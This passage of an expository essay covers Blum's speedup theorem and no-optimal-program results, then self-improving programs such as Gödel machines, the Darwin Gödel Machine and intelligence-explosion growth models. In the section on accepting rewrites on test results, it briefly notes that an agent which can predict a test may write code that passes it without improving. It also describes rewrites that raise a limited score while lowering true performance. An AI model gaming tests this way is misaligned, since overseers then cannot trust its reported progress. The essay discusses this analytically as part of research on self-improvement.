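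In Monroe's own example of such a problem, the input is a program N that can guess, an input x for N, and a number t, written as t ones. The answer is "yes" if no sequence of guesses leads N to accept x within t steps. Let M be a program that accepts exactly the "yes" inputs. Suppose N never accepts x, and M's running time on inputs with this N and x grows faster than any polynomial in t. We can then speed M up by adding a rule that accepts every input with this N and x. The rule is correct for all t because N never accepts x.

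Monroe proved that the problem has superpolynomial speedup exactly when every M has such a slow pair. If some M had no such pair, one could build an optimal program that runs other programs in parallel and uses M to check that they make no mistakes on inputs up to a certain length.

Because of the halting problem, no program can completely list the set of pairs in which N never accepts x, so a list of such rules can always grow. Monroe takes this parallel between problems that have no program and problems that have no best program as weak evidence for speedup. The evidence is weak because M does not have to contain a list of pairs, and a general method might handle every pair in polynomial time.

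The answer is different for programs that may make mistakes. Monroe cites Hirsch and Itsykson, who constructed a randomised program that recognises tautologies but may accept some non-tautologies with bounded probability. It is at most polynomially slower than any other program of this kind.

### Regular expressions with squaring

Some harder problems provably have no fastest program, even without assuming P ≠ NP. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer's example concerns regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings and that people often use to search text. The pattern a ∪ b describes the two strings a and b, and (ab)* describes any number of repetitions of ab, including none. Meyer and Stockmeyer also allowed squaring, where E² means E followed by E, so a very short pattern can describe a long string. Starting with a and squaring 100 times gives a string of 2¹⁰⁰ letters.

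The problem is to decide whether an expression leaves out any string. A program can do this with memory exponential in the length of the expression. Van Emde Boas explains that every program for the problem uses exponential memory on some infinite family of expressions, although another program can handle that whole family with memory proportional to the logarithm of the length.

He gives a short proof he heard from Hartmanis. It starts with an artificial set A, which resembles the set of Stockmeyer's that Chen and Flum used to derive Gödel's theorems, but limits memory instead of time. The strings in A have the form x#w, where x is the text of a program and w is any string. If the whole string has length n and x has length l, the string belongs to A when program x, given x#w as input, does not accept it within 2ⁿ/l cells of memory. Simulating program x multiplies its memory use by at most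 about l, so a program can decide membership in A with about 2ⁿ cells.

Suppose that a program with text y decides A. As with Stockmeyer's set, the program would be wrong about any string y#w that it rejected or that it accepted within the limit. It therefore accepts every string that begins with y# and uses more than 2ⁿ/l cells on each one. A new program can accept these strings as soon as it has read y#, and run program y on all other inputs.

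The second step transfers this result to regular expressions. Given a program that decides A with 2ⁿ cells, Stockmeyer constructed, for each string s, an expression that describes all strings except the complete records of runs in which the program accepts s. The expression omits at least one string exactly when s belongs to A.

A string fails to be such a record if it starts wrongly, ends wrongly or contains a wrong step. Describing a wrong step requires comparing symbols at corresponding places in two successive states of the memory, which are about 2ⁿ symbols apart. With squaring, the expression can describe a gap of this length using about n operations, so the whole expression is only a constant factor longer than s.

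Now let D be any program for the expression problem. Translating a string into an expression and running D on it decides A, so the combined program, whose text we call y, uses exponential memory on every string that begins with y#. The translation needs very little memory, so D must be what uses the exponential memory. A better program translates an expression back into a string and checks whether the string begins with y#. If it does, the program immediately answers that the expression leaves out some string. Otherwise, it runs D.

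Like the speedup for Stockmeyer's set, this one is effective, and it can be repeated indefinitely because each better program is also slow on some family of expressions. But the expressions that slow D down contain an encoding of D's own text, so they are unlikely to come up in practice.

This problem cannot have the exponential speedup on almost all inputs that Blum's theorem gives for some problems. Some program solves it with at most 2^(Kn) memory cells, where K is a constant and n is now the length of the expression. An exponentially better program would use at most Kn cells on all but finitely many expressions, but every program for the problem uses exponential memory on infinitely many.

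Van Emde Boas draws the same conclusion for other decidable theories, including Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. Fischer and Rabin had proved that every program that decides this theory takes doubly exponential time on some statements. Any such program also takes prohibitively long on infinitely many statements that are trivial to recognise as true.

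Chen and Flum prove more generally that no EXP-hard problem has an optimal recogniser, even up to a polynomial. A problem is EXP-hard if every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to it in polynomial time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White can force a win from a given chess position is EXP-hard when boards can be any size. Every program that recognises White's winning positions is therefore slower than some other program, by more than any polynomial, on infinitely many of them. Nobody has shown that recognising tautologies is EXP-hard, so this proof doesn't settle Krajíček and Pudlák's question.

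## What the theorem implies for programs that speed themselves up

Blum's theorem proves that, for certain functions f, every program has a much faster rival, but it does not prove that a program can keep rewriting itself into faster ones without end. Blum's 1971 result shows that no procedure can turn every program for f into a much faster one. However, a self-rewriting program only has to improve its own successive versions, and some programs can do this forever. It is less clear how much such an endless series of improvements achieves.

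### A self-rewriting program is still one program

Suppose a program rewrites its own code by a fixed rule. An interpreter can hold the current code in memory, run it and apply the rule whenever a rewrite is due. The starting code, the rule and the interpreter together form one ordinary program with a single index. This remains true if the rule is itself part of the code and gets rewritten, because the interpreter can update the rule in memory like the rest of the code.

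Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a related result about agents that can revise every part of themselves, including the part that makes the revisions. If the revisions follow effective rules, a later version can decide only questions that some program with the same outside sources of information could already decide. The result does not account for running time, so it sets no limit on how fast an agent improves.

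The parallel run from the argument about lists of programs also applies to speed. Suppose the process produces an endless list of programs that all compute f, each faster than the one before. Let P spend half its time producing this list and the other half running the listed programs under Levin's schedule, in which the kth program gets one step in every 2^k. P prints the first answer any of them gives.

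P is at most a constant factor slower than any program on the list, because the time needed to produce a program and its share of P's time don't depend on the input. If each version is exponentially faster than the last, P beats every version on large enough inputs, because it is also within a constant factor of the next one. We can write P before the process makes its first rewrite, so running the process for ever gives no speed advantage over P on large inputs.

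If f has exponential speedup, some program q for f is exponentially faster than P and, up to a constant factor, than every version the process ever produces. In van Emde Boas's construction, P has some index j, so no version reaches level j + 1. The process can keep producing faster programs forever, but from some point on they reach no new levels.

If f has an optimal program, there is a limit to how much a program for f can speed itself up. Sorting x numbers by comparing two at a time takes at least about x log x steps, so a sorting program that starts with a method taking x² steps can become at most about 50,000 times faster on a million numbers, ignoring constant factors.

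People could also tell the process something it can't find out, such as how many of the first k programs the construction eventually cancels. This can let it reach a faster program. But we can write any finite number of such hints into the starting code, which gives a new P and a new program that is much faster. Lu makes the corresponding point about computability, that finite training data cannot move an agent into a higher class because one could have built the data into a program.

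### An example of endless speedup

Testing whether a number is even takes one step if the program only has to read the last binary digit. Suppose version 0 of a program waits h(n) steps before making this test on n, where h is the function from the proof of Blum's theorem, with values 1, 3, 9, 513, 2⁵¹³ + 1 and so on. Version j waits h(n − j) steps, or not at all if n is at most j. The rewriting rule changes version j into version j + 1.

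Each rewrite cuts the running time on every sufficiently large input to less than the logarithm of the previous running time, and the process never ends. The table gives the total number of steps, including the test. P runs all the versions in parallel, and its row excludes the time needed to write them out.

| Program | Input 4 | Input 6 | Input 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 514 | h(6) + 1 | h(8) + 1 |
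| Version 2 | 4 | 514 | h(6) + 1 |
| Version 4 | 1 | 4 | 514 |
| Version 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Version 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Test without a wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P takes 2ⁿ steps on input n, because version n is the first to finish and its first turn comes at step 2ⁿ. For any fixed j, this is far less than h(n − j) once n is large, so P is faster than every version on large enough inputs. But the test without a wait takes one step on every input, so a single edit could have completely removed the delay that the process removes in stages.

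A program can therefore keep speeding itself up exponentially forever even when the function it computes has a fastest program. Endless acceleration is no evidence that the function has speedup in Blum's sense, or that the program is getting close to the fastest one.

### Accepting only rewrites with a proof

P can safely use the first answer it gets only because every version on the list is correct. A program that rewrites itself therefore needs a reliable rule for accepting or rejecting each rewrite.

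Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine that rewrites its own code only when it has a proof that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary method for its task and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward expected over the rest of its life. The search looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than continuing to run the present code. When the search finds such a proof, the machine switches. The replacement may change anything, including the proof search.

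Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is "globally optimal" if the axioms are consistent. The alternative to switching is to keep running the present code, which continues to search, so the proof already accounts for any better replacement the search would find later. For example, suppose replacement A would earn 100 units of reward and further search would soon find replacement B, worth 500. The machine cannot prove that it should switch to A, because waiting is better. But if finding B would take longer than the machine's remaining lifetime, and the present code would earn 50, the machine should switch to A. "Globally optimal" therefore means better than waiting, and a much better program may still exist.

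The Gödel machine's initial proof search is a version of Levin's universal search that runs programs that write proofs. Finding a proof that a 50-bit program can write takes about 2⁵⁰ times as long as running that program, even if the proof is thousands of bits long. Hutter's algorithm, which goes through all texts in order of length, would need far longer to reach such a proof. Schmidhuber adds in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* that Hutter's algorithm has to find a program that is provably correct on all inputs, even if only one input matters. The Gödel machine has to prove only what its utility function requires. It can also replace its own proof search with a faster one, and so reduce the huge constants in Hutter's bound, if it can prove that the change is worthwhile.

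Schmidhuber concedes that this proviso limits the machine. Even with unlimited resources, it must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful, and one can construct environments in which it never proves any improvement useful. He refers here to Blum's theorem, which he mistakenly describes as based on "certain incomputable predicates", although Blum's functions are computable.

Schmidhuber thinks we should not worry that a Gödel machine cannot adopt rewrites it cannot prove useful, because without such a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt a faster program because it did well when they tried it, without any proof. He has a stronger reply to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. The theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life meets only finitely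 many. This reply also applies to Blum's theorem. The main difficulty for a Gödel machine with a limited life is finding proofs in time. If the machine ran forever and computed one of Blum's functions correctly, it would still be a single program, so a much faster program would exist.

Some critics have asked whether the machine would ever make its first rewrite. It must first prove that switching now is better than anything it could gain by searching further. This is easy if pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, because no later discovery can improve on that. If there is no best program, or the axioms are too weak to prove which one is best, the proof may not exist. The machine would then search forever and keep its original method.

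Schmidhuber's example partly answers this objection. Doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof search uses almost no resources and leaves all later options open, so the machine doesn't need to know which program is best. But it still has to prove that the faster search will make equally good decisions later on. Schmidhuber writes that we usually do not know in advance whether a given method can be provably improved, so the objection stands for any realistic environment until someone produces such a proof.

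### Accepting rewrites on test results

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. Giving a coding agent an extra tool, for example, may help it in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system therefore tests its rewrites instead of proving them useful.

The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The language model stays the same throughout.

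The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without two of its features. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off. When the system kept only the latest agent and no archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage.

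The best agent also outperformed the starting agent with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems against 19.0 per cent. The agent that the system had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the starting agent's 20.0 per cent.

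Test scores can still be misleading. During the Polyglot run, the system tested agents on at most 50 exercises. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent in that testing but only 30.7 per cent on the full set. A score on 50 exercises has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so this gap could be due to chance. But choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour lucky agents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the part of itself that keeps the archive and picks the parents, so a fixed rule governs its rewrites. In *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor, agents can also edit the procedure that produces new agents. The system is more flexible, but it is still one program in the sense above. Other successors include the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem. Both appear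 in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

No test that always finishes can correctly judge whether every rewrite of a program is an improvement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with an argument like Turing's for the halting problem. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and count a rewrite as an improvement if it outputs 1. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program q that runs the test on itself, outputs 0 if the test accepts q, and outputs 1 if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. Moser and colleagues say that this result is close to Rice's theorem, and they extend it to randomized tests that are wrong at most a third of the time. The program q is contrived, but the danger is practical, because an agent that can predict a test can write code that passes it without being any better.

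If we limit the running time and the number of candidates, testing works perfectly because we can run them all, but only as measured by the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of rewrites that each raise the limited score and lower the true one. This can happen, for example, if each rewrite solves one more of the 100 problems in the test but fails on ten more problems outside it.

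Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit a different error, accepting a rewrite because of a lucky result. They fix a total error budget and divide it among all future tests. With a budget of 5 per cent, for instance, the first test could have a 2.5 per cent chance of accepting a rewrite that is no improvement, the second 1.25 per cent, and so on. The chance of ever accepting such a rewrite stays below 5 per cent, however many the system considers. But later tests become very strict and miss more real improvements. The guarantee also covers only the measured objective, so it doesn't prevent the drift that Moser and colleagues describe.

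Accepting a rewritten program because it passes tests resembles accepting a pseudo-speedup, because in both cases the new program may be wrong on inputs that nobody has checked. But a pseudo-speedup is wrong on only finitely many inputs, while a program that passes 200 tests may fail on infinitely many others. The aims also differ, since a pseudo-speedup is meant to compute the same function as the old program in less time, whereas a rewritten coding agent is useful because it gives different answers on problems that the old one got wrong.

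### Complexity theory in the debate about an intelligence explosion

In 1965 I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. He called this an intelligence explosion. Blum's theorem rarely comes up in the debate about this idea. Schmidhuber cites it, but only as a limit on what his machine can prove. Most arguments from complexity theory rely on other results.

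Ramez Naam makes one such argument in a blog post that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. He argues that creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2 in one round of work, and the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, then a mind of intelligence x can build one of intelligence 2√x. Starting from 1, successive minds have intelligence 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, never exceeding 4. Naam also claims, more pessimistically, that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design one 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That figure assumes that a mind can at most build its equal, but the team in his example has already built something twice as intelligent.

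*Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that Naam's argument assumes fixed resources. If the available computing power doubles every round in the same model, the sequence becomes 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on, without limit. Whether intelligence explodes in this model depends on how fast difficulty and resources grow, and complexity theory doesn't determine either growth rate.

The essay's broader point is that hardness results concern exact answers, worst cases and inputs of unlimited size. The travelling salesman problem is hard in this sense, yet programs have found the best route through 85,900 cities and a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the best. Chess on boards of any size is EXP-hard, but computers beat all human players on the standard board. An AI could therefore far surpass people without solving any hard problem in general. This is a good reply to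 anyone who infers a limit on AI from hardness results alone, but it does not show that each improvement would make the next one easier, which an intelligence explosion requires.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists computational complexity among Toby Walsh's reasons for thinking that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. Roman Yampolskiy discusses another argument, from Matt Mahoney, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). If a program rewrites itself without outside information, anyone can reproduce the nth version from the first version and n. The nth version therefore contains only about log n more bits of information than the first, or about 20 more after a million rewrites. This limit on information is sound, but it doesn't limit speed, because the versions in the example above differ only in the number j and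 each is exponentially faster than the last.

The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* argues that neither the halting problem nor Gödel's theorems prevent self-improvement, because a program that improves itself doesn't have to analyse every possible program. It can answer "don't know" about the difficult ones and try another change. This argument is right, and it applies equally to Blum's theorem on effective speedup. But the post accepts that no AI can beat the lower bounds on a problem's running time, and predicts that progress will slow once the AI has found the easier improvements.

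*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) defines a class of systems that write their own successors and simulates a restricted version. In the simulation, running time grows only as the logarithm of the number of programs to search. For a million programs, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. This result is encouraging for search, but it applies to a finite collection of programs, which always has a best member.

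Neither side would gain much by citing Blum's theorem. Someone who expects an explosion would need a useful task with speedup on almost all inputs, but *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) points out that Blum's function is an artificial construction. A skeptic could use the parallel run to show that a self-rewriting program never gets beyond a certain program P, but P may be far faster than anything people have written, so this limit could be too high to matter.

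### Measured gains, growth models and capability

Blum's theorem also does not help interpret measured speedups. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the speedup its models achieved on a task of making training code run faster rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. This is strong evidence of progress on that task, but it is a finite gain on a fixed piece of work. Blum's theorem concerns what happens on all but finitely many inputs, so it is consistent with the next model reaching 500-fold and with no model ever exceeding 60-fold.

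Models of growth describe how quickly improvements follow one another, and the theorem doesn't determine that either. Toby Ord analyzes several in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In the usual model, the capability A of an AI system grows at the rate k × A^r. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 2, k = 1 per year and a starting value of 1, A reaches 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years, and passes every finite level before the end of the first year. Ord shows that growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, for example when the rate is proportional to A × log A.

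The value of r depends on assumptions about research. In one version, r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ falls when researchers duplicate each other's work and β rises as new ideas become harder to find. With λ = 0.8, r is 1.3 if β is 0.5, but only 0.8 if β is 1. Whether growth explodes therefore depends on λ and β, which researchers must estimate from the history of research.

Ord puts most weight on the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. If this is never less than a month, there are at most 12 generations in a year, and A stays finite however large each improvement is. A vertical rise requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Blum's theorem guarantees only that faster programs exist, and it puts no limit on how long it takes to find the next one.

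Ord also notes that models in which A measures computational efficiency describe an explosion of efficiency, or of the amount of AI labour, and not of intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. All programs for the same function give the same answers, so a chess program that chooses the same moves in a second instead of a minute doesn't play any better, although it may win games it used to lose on time. If it uses the other 59 seconds to look further ahead, it may choose better moves, but then it is computing a different function.
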